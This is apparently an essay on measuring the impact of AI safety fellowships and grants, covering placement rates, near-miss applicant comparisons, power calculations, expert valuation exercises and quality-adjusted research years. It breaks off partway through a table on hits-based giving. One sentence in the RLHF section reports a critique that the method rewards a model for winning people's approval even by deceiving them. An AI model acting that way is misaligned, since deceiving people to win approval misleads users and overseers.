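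Tracking people through their profiles has a problem similar to survey non-response. Clay could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he thought was between a third and a half of all alumni. Someone who left for a bank has less reason to mention a safety fellowship than someone applying for safety jobs. If the profiles covered half of all alumni and 80% of that half were in the field, the share for all alumni could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The data also included people who were still on a fellowship, and it would be odd to count them as having stayed in the field afterwards.

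Clay's more solid finding is that 139 of the 647 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Nine people had gone directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp. If every programme publishes its own placement rate, two or three of them can count the same person as a success, and a funder who adds up the placements will overestimate the number of researchers. He said several fellowship leaders badly wanted to know how many people would have entered the field without a given fellowship, and he asked for ideas on how to find out.

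### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety checked what 17 of the field's training programmes had published about their results. The evaluator estimated that such programmes had received at least $70 million.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
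| The response rate behind its outcome figures | 2 |
| A fully loaded cost per outcome | 1 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

A fully loaded cost includes stipends, staff, rent and everything else a programme spends. The lack of comparison groups matters most, because every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on asking its own participants. The programmes have scores and contact details for the applicants they narrowly rejected, and the evaluator proposed using those applicants as a comparison group (the subject of the next section).

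Some published numbers are close to useless. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without saying which roles counted or how many graduates it had asked. LASR Labs, a research programme, said only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for policy careers, gave its figure of 70% in an appeal for donations, but included the numbers behind it, 58 out of 83. Programmes that had published full reports tended to claim less. Several gave different figures in different places, which the evaluator attributed to old numbers staying online after someone had updated the evidence.

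Of the 17 programmes in the audit, only AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. One of MATS's leaders thought the camp did this because it was struggling to raise money and needed the evidence, while better-funded programmes didn't. He added that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS that it never made public. The audit therefore measures what outsiders can check, and funders may know much more. But applicants choosing between fellowships, and small donors deciding which to support, have to rely on what is public.

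The audit immediately prompted ML4Good, which runs free eight-day residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI risk, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included the response rate to ML4Good's alumni survey, an attempt to estimate results for the people who hadn't replied, a fully loaded cost per outcome, and a list of caveats. ML4Good had chosen its outcome measures before it ran the survey but after the bootcamps, when staff may already have heard which alumni had found jobs.

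ML4Good had no comparison group and said it would aim for one with its next cohort. To get more people to reply to its later surveys, it has participants commit to them when they apply. A larger programme could easily do the same.

### What a placement rate leaves out

Several people who run or work with these programmes replied that the audit had looked for too few kinds of benefit. The leader from MATS said that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't need to be the only reason they get there. A placement rate can miss this benefit completely. Suppose 60 out of 100 participants would have found a safety job after 12 months without any programme, and the programme gets them there after 4. At 18 months, 60 people are in safety jobs either way, but with the programme they have worked a total of 60 × 14 = 840 months instead of 60 ×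 6 = 360.

A programme that claims to get people into safety work sooner should record when each person started their first safety job, and count the months they had worked by a fixed date. The evidence so far is limited. MATS's leader pointed to its 2024 alumni survey, in which 10% said the programme had sped up their publications by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Those answers don't show how much sooner alumni found work.

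Screening is another benefit, because employers can save time by relying on the judgement of a programme that has picked a few people out of thousands and watched them work for three months. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had helped them by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. Skills come first in MATS's own table, although its summary says that connections and résumés dominate the list. That is true only if the three answers about reputation and contacts are added together.

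If much of the benefit comes from a stronger résumé, alumni will tend to overstate what the field gained, since the runner-up for their job might have done it just as well. The employer still gains an easier search, and perhaps a better match. The evaluator behind the audit accepted that this was a real service, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. If a manager says that a candidate's place in MATS saved 40 hours of interviews, a funder can credit the programme with that time even if the runner-up was just as good.

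Placement rates also count everyone equally. Someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good runs the bootcamps mainly for the three best of about 15 participants, and roughly expects those three to achieve more than the other 12 combined. If two of the three go into safety and the other 12 don't, the placement rate is 13%, but the bootcamp may still have been a success. A bootcamp with a high placement rate may also have failed, if its best participants didn't go into safety. A short description of what each person does now is more useful here than any percentage, and for a group of 15 it would fit on two pages.

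MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. A placement rate counts each founder as one job, however many people the startup goes on to employ. Apollo Research is the best-known example. One of its founders told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. But he had also attended AI Safety Camp, and Arb reports that the camp's organisers list two Apollo founders and four other Apollo jobs among their alumni's achievements. Both programmes may have been necessary, or the camp may have mattered much less than MATS. Asking the founders what they would have done after attending only one of the two could help clarify this.

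## Comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed

Alumni can only guess what they would have done without a programme, but anyone can look up what rejected applicants did instead. It is fairer to compare alumni with *near-miss applicants*, whose scores fell just below the acceptance line, than with all rejected applicants, many of whom were much weaker candidates.

*Regression discontinuity* estimates an effect by comparing people just above a cutoff score with people just below it. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) dates the method to 1960 and describes it as now among the most credible ways to measure an effect without an experiment. None of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published such a comparison.

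### How to run the comparison

The steps are the same for a training programme and for a fund that scores applications for salary grants:

1. Find the stored score and decision for every applicant in past rounds, and the cutoff for each round.
2. Choose one main outcome, such as full-time AI safety work 18 months after the decision. (Rejected applicants have no graduation date, so the clock has to start at the decision.)
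3. Publish the plan, with a date stamp, before anyone looks up the outcomes.
4. Search public records for everyone within a chosen distance of the cutoff, spending the same time on each person.
5. Have someone who doesn't know who got in decide which jobs count.
6. Estimate the jump in the outcome at the cutoff.

The comparison has to allow for people with higher scores tending to do better even without a grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of applicants up to 10 marks above the cutoff are in safety work after 18 months, compared with 45% of those up to 10 marks below it, and that the accepted group's average score is about 10 marks higher. If the share in safety work rises by half a percentage point with each extra mark, the difference in scores accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points, leaving a jump of 10 at the cutoff. In practice, an evaluator fits one line to the accepted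 applicants and another to the rejected ones, then measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

Some accepted applicants turn down their place, and some who narrowly missed get in later from a waiting list. Statisticians call this a fuzzy design. If 90% of people just above the line take part, 15% of those just below it do, and the two groups' outcomes differ by 10 percentage points, the effect of taking part is 10 / (0.90 − 0.15), or about 13 percentage points.

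Cattaneo and Titiunik consider the most important threat to be people who can precisely control which side of the line they land on. In a fellowship, reviewers have that control, not applicants. A reviewer who knows that the pass mark is 70 may raise a promising applicant's score from 69 to 71, and the people just above the line will include the reviewers' favourites. An unusually large number of scores just above the pass mark is a warning sign. So is a jump at the pass mark in something the programme can't have affected, such as publications before the application.

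Programmes also need to consider consent, because applicants gave their details for a selection decision, not for a study of their careers. The evaluator behind the audit thinks a programme needs either fresh consent or a documented assessment showing a legitimate interest in the research. The analyst should work without names, and the results shouldn't describe any individual. Asking for consent afterwards could bias the comparison, since happy alumni are more likely to agree than people who were turned away and left the field. A checkbox on the application form avoids this, because applicants answer it before they know the decision.

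Publishing the plan in advance matters because, as a commenter on the audit pointed out, a programme could otherwise run the comparison privately and release only a flattering result. The plan should also specify how close to the cutoff applicants must be to be included, or the analyst could try several distances and keep the best result.

Step 5 is difficult because a fellow's LinkedIn profile often names the fellowship. One person could copy each applicant's employer, job title and job description into a list, leaving out names and fellowships, and a second person could classify the jobs. Applicants who narrowly missed may also be harder to find than fellows, because programmes publicise their alumni. Another commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they do now, which would cost $5,000 for 100 people.

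### What the method found elsewhere

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied the method to Dutch research grants of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. The funder used a hard threshold, so every winner had a higher score than every loser. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers:

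| | Narrowly missed | Narrowly won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a midcareer grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a midcareer grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won a first grant raised more than twice as much in later grants as those who narrowly missed, a difference of about €180,000. Elsewhere in the ranking, neighbouring applicants had similar chances of winning a midcareer grant, so the gap is hard to attribute to ability.

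Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply for a midcareer grant, although they had not left academia or moved abroad. Among those who applied, 25% of the narrow losers won one (10 / 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners (26 / 59). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of all the narrow losers would have won a grant instead of 10%. On that basis, fewer applications explain a little under a third of the 16-point gap.

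Winning a Dutch grant made no visible difference to publications or citations, whereas the study of US health grants described earlier found a small rise in publications. The Dutch grants would therefore have looked successful to a funder that measured careers but not to one that measured research output. Safety programmes could get a similarly mixed result. If employers use a fellowship to filter candidates, fellows will get more safety jobs than near-misses even if they learned nothing. To test for this, a study could also have specialists rate both groups' work without knowing who had been a fellow.

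The Dutch effect was unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding won more later, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among the 1,699 applicants closest to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the programmes had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate one. Even so, most of the 11-point gap seems to have come from differences between the applicants. A safety programme that compared its fellows with everyone it rejected could overstate its effect by as much.

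Traag and colleagues also examined a claim that narrowly missing a grant makes young scientists stronger. Among those who applied again, near-misses had better-cited work than narrow winners. But there was no clear difference once the comparison included people who never reapplied, probably because the rejected scientists who tried again were mostly the stronger ones. A safety programme would make the same mistake if it compared only the people who had stayed in the field.

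The method can also help separate the effects of a programme's parts. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, studied Start-Up Chile, which gives young companies about $40,000 and shared office space. A second competition admits about a fifth of them to a "school" with mentors, monthly progress meetings and introductions. The researchers searched the web to find out how all 3,258 applicants had done, and also ran two surveys.

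They found no evidence that money and office space helped companies near the first cutoff. Near the second cutoff, the school roughly doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8. A result like this would help a safety funder choose between salary grants and mentored fellowships. But only 59 companies attended the school, and the publicity they got from being chosen may explain some of their growth. Leatherbee was also on the programme's advisory board.

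### How many applicants a study needs

The simplest analysis ignores exact scores and compares the share of each group in safety work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ is the share of accepted applicants in safety work and *p*₂ the share of near-misses. Two examples are:

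- 60% against 45%: 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.15² ≈ 170 per group
- 75% against 45%: 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2475) / 0.30² ≈ 38 per group

A discontinuity analysis needs more people than a randomized trial because it has to separate the effect of getting in from the effect of having a high score, and people with high scores are nearly always the ones who get in. Development Impact's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, by the World Bank economist David McKenzie, gives the sample size multiplier as 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between acceptance and score. With the cutoff in the middle, the multiplier is 2.75 if the scores follow a bell curve and 4 if they are evenly spread.

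Those figures assume the analyst uses every score. Analysts usually discard people far from the cutoff, because their results are weak evidence of what happens at the cutoff. Deke and Dragoset, in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, used data from four education studies and found that discarding those people raised the multiplier to between 9 and 17.

| Analysis | Multiplier | People per group, 60% against 45% | People per group, 75% against 45% |
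|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 1 | 170 | 38 |
| Discontinuity, bell-curve scores | 2.75 | 470 | 105 |
| Discontinuity, evenly spread scores | 4 | 680 | 150 |
| Discontinuity, distant scores discarded | 9–17 | 1,500–2,900 | 340–650 |

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. It made about 120 offers and waitlisted roughly 63 other applicants. At that rate, MATS would need three rounds to collect 170 near-misses and eleven to collect 680. Most of the other 2,000 applicants were probably too far below the cutoff to be useful for this comparison. A programme with 15 or 30 places would take far longer, so small programmes have to pool their data.

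MATS has no obvious line between accepted applicants and those who narrowly missed. It uses a central score to decide which applicants reach the mentors, but that cutoff doesn't work for this comparison. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* shows that mentors ranked none of the 14 applicants who cleared it in the usual way by the smallest margin, so people just above the cutoff missed out just like those below it. The decision that matters comes later and is split between the mentors. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* lists 46 mentors or teams, most of which ranked fewer than ten applicants.

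The Dutch study shows how to combine many small competitions. The last person each mentor or programme accepts becomes +1 and the first person it refuses becomes −1, whatever scale the original scores used. The pooled result is an average, so it can't show which programmes work. The same person can also be a near-miss for one programme and a fellow at another. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who had been rejected by two other fellowships before applying to MATS, where eight of nine mentor groups rejected them. If near-misses often get in elsewhere, the jump will understate what a programme would add on its own, as may have happened with the US health grants.

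A study that is too small can mislead people as well as waste time. Suppose a programme raises the share of people in safety work from 45% to 55%, and someone compares 60 fellows with 60 near-misses. The difference between the groups would have to reach about 18 percentage points to count as significant, so any significant benefit would be at least 1.8 times the true one. If programmes publish only significant results, readers will see exaggerated estimates and miss the rest.

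This seems to have happened in political science. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, collected 45 studies from three leading journals. About three times as many main results fell just above the usual significance threshold as just below it, and most of the studies they could reanalyse were too small to detect anything but large effects. They recommend registering analysis plans and running only studies with enough data. An evaluator can check in advance whether a study will have enough data, using free software such as *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026).

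### How noisy the rankings are

Simply comparing the two groups requires far fewer people, but it is fair only if applicants on either side of the acceptance cutoff are about equally promising. This is probably close to true for applicants very near the cutoff.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what MATS knew about fellows when they applied with how their mentors later rated them. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS concludes that fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork". That may be a little too pessimistic, because the analysis covers only people who got in. Applications would look more informative if mentors had also rated the weak applicants whom MATS turned away.

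*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Chan, 2023) includes data from an anonymous senior researcher. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising each seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the ratings changed by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.37. That spread is large given that most of the ratings were between 5 and 8, so the first impressions were about right on average but often wrong about individuals. Of the two people who now seemed most promising, one had originally seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

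The researcher didn't take these numbers too seriously, because the early ratings were guesses made years later. Hindsight bias probably pulled those guesses towards what the researcher had since learned, so the real first impressions were probably even less accurate. Those impressions also came from meetings, and a programme that sets tests and reads references may judge applicants better.

Rankings do help distinguish applicants who are far apart. In the Dutch study, higher-ranked applicants had better publication records both before and after the competition. So I would trust a plain comparison of the five people on each side of the funding line much more than a comparison of the fifty on each side. When two reviewers have scored the same application, a programme can also check how far apart their scores usually are. If they often differ by 10 marks, a gap of 3 marks between two applicants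 means very little.

Chan wrote the post partly because he knew people who had given up on AI safety after MATS or another programme rejected them. The unsuccessful Dutch applicants who stopped applying may have been similarly discouraged. Near-misses may therefore not show what would have happened without the programme. If 60% of accepted applicants and 45% of near-misses work in safety, but 50% of the near-misses would have done so had the programme never existed, then 5 points of the 15-point gap are harm done by rejection. A friendlier rejection letter might be the cheapest way to reduce that harm.

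### Marginal entrants, top performers and lotteries

The evaluator behind the audit proposed near-miss studies in 2026, and several people who run or work with training programmes objected. The ML4Good rater who cares most about the three best participants agreed that the 15th and 16th candidates are much alike, but pointed out that a near-miss study would never compare the top three with similar people who didn't get in.

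The evaluator replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to have reached a safety job anyway, so the programme may make more difference to the people near the line. The disagreement depends on how much the bootcamp raises each group's chances of going into AI safety, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of the three best applicants would do work worth 10 units in AI safety, and each of the other 12 would do work worth 1 unit. If the bootcamp raises the chance that each of the 12 goes into the field by 20 percentage points, it gains 12 × 1 × 0.20 = 2.4 units from them. It gains 3 × 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 units from the best three if it raises their chance by 5 points, and 3 units if it raises it by 10. A near-miss study can estimate the 20-point effect, but not whether the effect on the best three is 5 points or 10.

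One of MATS's leaders argued that the strongest applicants would presumably go somewhere better if they could. That suggests MATS was their best option at the time, but it doesn't show how long they would have waited for another. Better evidence might come from strong applicants who won a place but couldn't take it, for example because they didn't get a visa. There won't be many of them, but following even a dozen of their careers would be informative.

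A near-miss study helps a funder decide whether a programme should grow from 60 places to 70, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the programme should exist. Whether to expand is still well worth answering, because funders are currently paying for rapid growth.

The ML4Good rater also objected that a cutoff isn't always arbitrary. Some programmes admit everyone who clears a fixed bar, so they run a larger cohort if 25 people pass instead of 15. The method still works with a fixed bar, as long as nothing else about the applicants changes suddenly at the cutoff. But reviewers can more easily nudge a favourite over a fixed bar because they know it in advance. If a programme instead fills 60 places, nobody knows beforehand exactly where the cutoff will fall.

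A commenter who works in global health wanted MATS to run a more rigorous test by choosing at random among its best applicants for one round. The leader from MATS gave three reasons against this. He expects AI to match human abilities within a few years, so every cohort matters. The mentors are volunteers, and top mentors want to choose whom they work with. The results would also come too slowly. Other commenters discussed whether a lottery would be fair to the person ranked first. One thought it could be, if the programme admitted from the start that its rankings were noisy.

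A smaller lottery would address some of these objections. Each mentor could choose most fellows as usual, then name two candidates for the last place and pick between them by coin toss. If 40 mentors did this, there would be 40 people in each group, just enough to detect a rise from 45% to 75%. A lottery needs no adjustment for scores, so the multipliers in the table would not apply. The programme would also lose very little, provided the mentors had no strong preference between the two candidates.

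A lottery for places in early 2027 would give its main result in the second half of 2028, which may be too late if the leader from MATS is right about the pace of AI. The evaluator answered that time pressure is a reason to prefer a retrospective study, which doesn't randomise anyone, impose a fellow on a mentor or make any cohort worse. For people who applied in 2024, the 18-month follow-up period is already over. If the programmes still have their scores, someone could start looking up those applicants this month.

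## Valuing unlike results and judging a whole portfolio

Suppose a fellowship put ten extra people into safety jobs, a think tank got one clause into a law, and a professor wrote a paper whose method three AI companies now use. All three grants worked. To decide where the next million dollars should go, the funder still has to compare them, and it can do so in three ways:

- ask experts how many times more valuable one result is than another
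- convert every result into a common unit, such as a year of good research
- multiply the probabilities along the path from the grant to a lower risk of catastrophe.

### Six researchers and nine grants

For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare nine grants that were then about four years old. He picked friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted, including Gavin Leech of Arb Research. They estimated how much each grant had added compared with the others, with a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

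Five of the participants valued the grants twice. First they used an app that showed them pairs of grants, and estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other. Then they filled in a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and each reference grant with one year of Paul Christiano's work. The tree could also lead to an absolute figure. For example, one participant guessed that a year of Christiano's work cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.03%. The exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including Sempere's time.

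The same person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap in 19 of the 45 cases (42%), including six of one participant's nine. When two ranges for one quantity don't overlap, at least one of them must be wrong, so if each range had been 90% reliable, this would have happened at most 20% of the time. Sempere also thought the ranges were mostly too narrow.

After seeing their two sets of estimates side by side, participants gave a best guess, and many assigned most of the value to a single grant. One gave 71% of the total to a $429,770 grant for GovAI, then part of Oxford University, and 21% to scholarships for two researchers, leaving 8% for the other seven grants. Participants thought several grants were close to worthless and disagreed about whether any had done harm.

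About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. This time their ranges for GovAI all overlapped. On a scale where the nine grants add up to roughly 100, the narrowest range was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. The overlap is weak evidence of agreement, because the widest range would overlap with almost anything, and the person who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm.

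### Accuracy or conformity

The participants may have converged because someone knew what had become of a grantee and told the others. They may also have deferred to whoever sounded most confident. Sempere considers the convergence weak evidence of accuracy. He argues that reasonable people who share what they know should end up agreeing, so continued disagreement would have been a bad sign.

"Weak" seems right to me. All the participants had read the same briefing by Sempere, which included some of his opinions of the grants. This didn't worry him much, since an accurate anchor does little harm. A commenter replied that he would naturally think so, because the opinions were his. One participant missed the discussion and only read the notes, and that person's range still overlapped with the others. This suggests that pressure in the room doesn't fully explain the overlap, but the notes also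 showed what everyone else thought.

Sempere suggests having a separate group make its own estimates. A funder could get part of the benefit by splitting the same six people into two groups of three that don't talk to each other. If each group agreed on a different favourite, the discussions would be producing agreement without much knowledge.

Separate groups can still share a bias. Answers to an informal survey that Scott Alexander ran in 2024 implied that making US AI policy 5% better was worth about as much as giving a good grantmaker another $8.1 million, or as having 13 more academics do technical safety work. One reader, who admitted to being biased, thought this value for policy was far too low, because the US government can bind every leading AI company, and thought the respondents overrated their own community. Polling more people from that community wouldn't show whether the reader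 was right.

Experts also differ in how unequal they think results are. In Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), an earlier experiment with six researchers, one participant valued the top item at about 100,000 times the bottom one, while for Leech the ratio was in the trillions. A simple average of their raw numbers would mostly reflect Leech's favourites.

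### The quality-adjusted research year

A common unit forces people to say why one result is worth more than another. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses the *quality-adjusted research year*, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. For each participant in a programme, the center calculates

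QARYs = *S* × *A* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *H*(*t*) × *R*(*t*) × *P*(*t*) × *D*(*t*) × *K*(*t*) d*t*

*S* is a weight for the type of job and *A* is ability. The other terms can change over the 60 years after the programme starts: *H* is the amount of research work per year, *R* the relevance of the topic, *P* productivity compared with the person's peak, *D* the discount for later work, and *K* the chance that the person is still in AI. The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

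The weights largely determine the results. A professor counts as 10 research scientists, and an engineer or PhD student counts as a tenth of a research scientist. Research done a year from now counts for 20% less than research done today. Work on trojans, another name for the backdoors that Timaeus planned to detect, counts as 10 times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness.

One of the programmes was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a $65,000 prize competition at a machine learning conference. The center assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were equally likely to be working already on trojans, with a relevance of 10, or on something with a relevance of 0.1. That makes their average 5.05. It then assumed that the competition moved 2% of their later research to trojans:

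5.05 + 0.02 × (10 − 5.05) ≈ 5.15

Adding the work done during the competition and applying the other terms gives 26 QARYs, or 390 per million dollars. Paying a talented scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year came to 170 per million. That year counts as 84 QARYs because the center assumed ten times the average ability and ten times the relevance, then took off a little for time and productivity. A $5,200 social event at a conference came to 29,000 per million, since it cost about $15 per person and attracted many professors, but the center pointed out that such events are hard to scale up.

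Nobody had checked what the participants worked on afterwards. The center says that it got most of its assumptions second-hand "following a short moment of thought", and that switching between two plausible views of how relevant topics are could change a result more than a thousandfold. It was also rating its own portfolio, and its own staff judged relevance. It recommends that future assessments compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. The near-miss applicants in the previous section could serve as that group.

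The discount rate is another contested assumption. At 20% a year, one year of research today is worth the same as six years of research eight years from now. Someone who instead expects better AI models to make research 20% more valuable each year would value a year of research today the same as only 0.23 of a year eight years from now. The center explains in *Modeling the impact of AI safety field-building programs* that this choice could decide whether programmes for students look better or worse than those for professionals.

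The same introduction acknowledges that QARYs give no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. The unit therefore can't compare the think tank's clause with the fellowship or the professor's paper, though it can compare those two if someone estimates how much research the paper saved or redirected. The center suggests setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, which would mean asking experts again.

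Units also depend on accurate basic data. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Chen and Abramovitch proposed a quality-adjusted viewer-minute. They multiplied the minutes people had watched by scores for the audience, for how well the video conveyed its message, and for how good the message was. The audience score is 1 for an average viewer and might be a billion for an audience of only the US president. One creator replied that they had underestimated his viewing time by an order of magnitude and recorded his costs as $24,000 instead of $8,000. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389 viewer-minutes per dollar. He had an obvious interest in a higher score, but anyone with access to his accounts could check his costs and viewing figures. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes the more basic objection that minutes watched are the wrong thing to count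 if the aim is to get people to act.

### The GovAI estimate

The most ambitious method puts every result on the scale that safety funders ultimately care about, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Sempere tried this for GovAI with some very quick numbers. He considered one way it might matter, through the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work:

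1. There is a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030.
2. If so, there is a 30% chance that it happens in Britain.
3. If so, there is a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it.
4. In that case, GovAI raises the chance that things go well from 50% to 55%.

Multiplying these gives

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 0.16%

Sempere gives 0.081%, exactly half as much. He probably also multiplied by the initial 50%, which was a mistake because the rise of five percentage points is already the whole change. He then replaces each number with a range, lowering the last one to between 0.1 and 10 points, and gets 0.52%. He calls this about six times the first estimate and finds the difference unsurprising. A few lines later he gives the figure as 0.72%.

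The averages of his four ranges are about 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6%, which multiply to 0.052%. The 0.52% figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point.

| Version | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| First estimate, as printed | 0.081% |
| First estimate, from the stated inputs | 0.16% |
| Version with ranges, as printed | 0.52% |
| Version with ranges, as quoted later | 0.72% |
| Version with ranges, recalculated | 0.052% |

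The highest figure is 14 times the lowest, and the only real change of opinion between them is a lower guess for the last link. Sempere estimates things for a living and would notice at once if a restaurant bill were ten times too high, but nobody can tell intuitively whether a research group ought to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.05% or 0.5%.

People also disagree about the substance. Sempere chose five points largely because Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, now had a senior strategy job at DeepMind. He called this very crude and could imagine a better estimate below half a point or above five. A commenter thought the total was too optimistic, but also that it left out what was probably GovAI's most important contribution, bringing people into the field. The 12% is also a forecast from 2022, and someone repeating the calculation today would probably choose a much higher number, which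 would make the 2018 grant look better even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

Multiplying small probabilities by an enormous prize can also make the test too easy to pass. Sempere cites another writer's view that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01% reduction in risk. Even if GovAI reduced risk by only 0.052%, its work would be worth at least $520 million, over a thousand times the 2018 grant. The estimate covers all of GovAI's work, so the grant deserves credit for only part of that value. Most safety grants would look excellent at that price, so the figure doesn't help a funder choose between GovAI and a fellowship.

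Even so, the chain is much easier to check than the experts' comparisons. Sempere published his steps, so readers can find the mistakes, but they can't check how a participant arrived at 71%. He recommended quick comparisons for minor decisions and explicit chains for important ones. A funder who follows this advice should have a second person redo the multiplication from the stated inputs.

### Disagreement about whether a result was good

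When Sempere combined his participants' estimates, the calculation failed wherever someone had given a grant a negative value, because the kind of average he used works only for positive numbers. This limitation matters because knowledgeable people consider some of the field's best-known results harmful.

The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on it, arguing that researchers couldn't make progress on harder safety problems until a basic solution existed, and that many of the more advanced proposals reuse parts of RLHF. Critics reply that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up dangerous progress. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* adds worries about the method itself, including that it rewards a model for winning people's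 approval, even by deceiving them.

Christiano argued in the post that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' profits. Oliver Habryka, who led LessWrong, disagreed. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano found that implausible. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

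The two then narrowed their factual dispute considerably, but did not agree on whether the research had been worth doing. In the comments on Christiano's post, Habryka said he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5%, and guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka still thought this money did three to five times as much to hasten AI as other investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. In a footnote he later added to the post, Christiano made a wild guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

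This can easily happen when a large benefit comes with a large harm. Suppose two evaluators agree that a method did 10 units of good, but one puts the harm at 8 units and the other at 12. Their totals are +2 and −2, which average to zero, the same as for a grant that achieved nothing. A funder can forget about the grant that achieved nothing, but should find out what the evaluators disagree about in the disputed one before funding more work like it. For RLHF, one such question is how much a lost week matters. Christiano thought it mattered little because so few people were doing useful safety work in 2018.

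A funder who discounts a method's harms because someone else would soon have invented it should also discount its benefits. One commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no net effect. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. But developing a method sooner brings forward its harms as well as its benefits.

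### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy announced in 2016 that it would practise *hits-based giving*, funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few enormous successes will make up for them. It was open to projects with a more than 90% chance of failure. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths has the same expected result as a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500. Open Philanthropy's examples of hits-based giving included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

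Those examples show that hits exist but not how many failures funders also paid for. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, worried that a funder with poor judgement would be giving at random, and that the famous cases might be the few successes among a much larger number of bad bets. He proposed taking the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and comparing the value of their biggest hits with their total spending. He offered $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who would do the work, and found a volunteer. The project ended in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and those that did had usually started them after 2000.

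If most of the value comes from hits, the average result in a small sample is a poor guide to the whole portfolio. Suppose 5% of a fund's grants are hits worth $10 million each and the rest are worth nothing, so the true average is $500,000 per grant. If a reviewer looks at 23 grants, the number in Sempere's retrospective of the Long-Term Future Fund, the chance that none is a hit is 0.95²³, or 31%.

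| Hits among 23 grants | Chance if 5% are hits | Chance if 10% are hits | Average value the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% | $0 |
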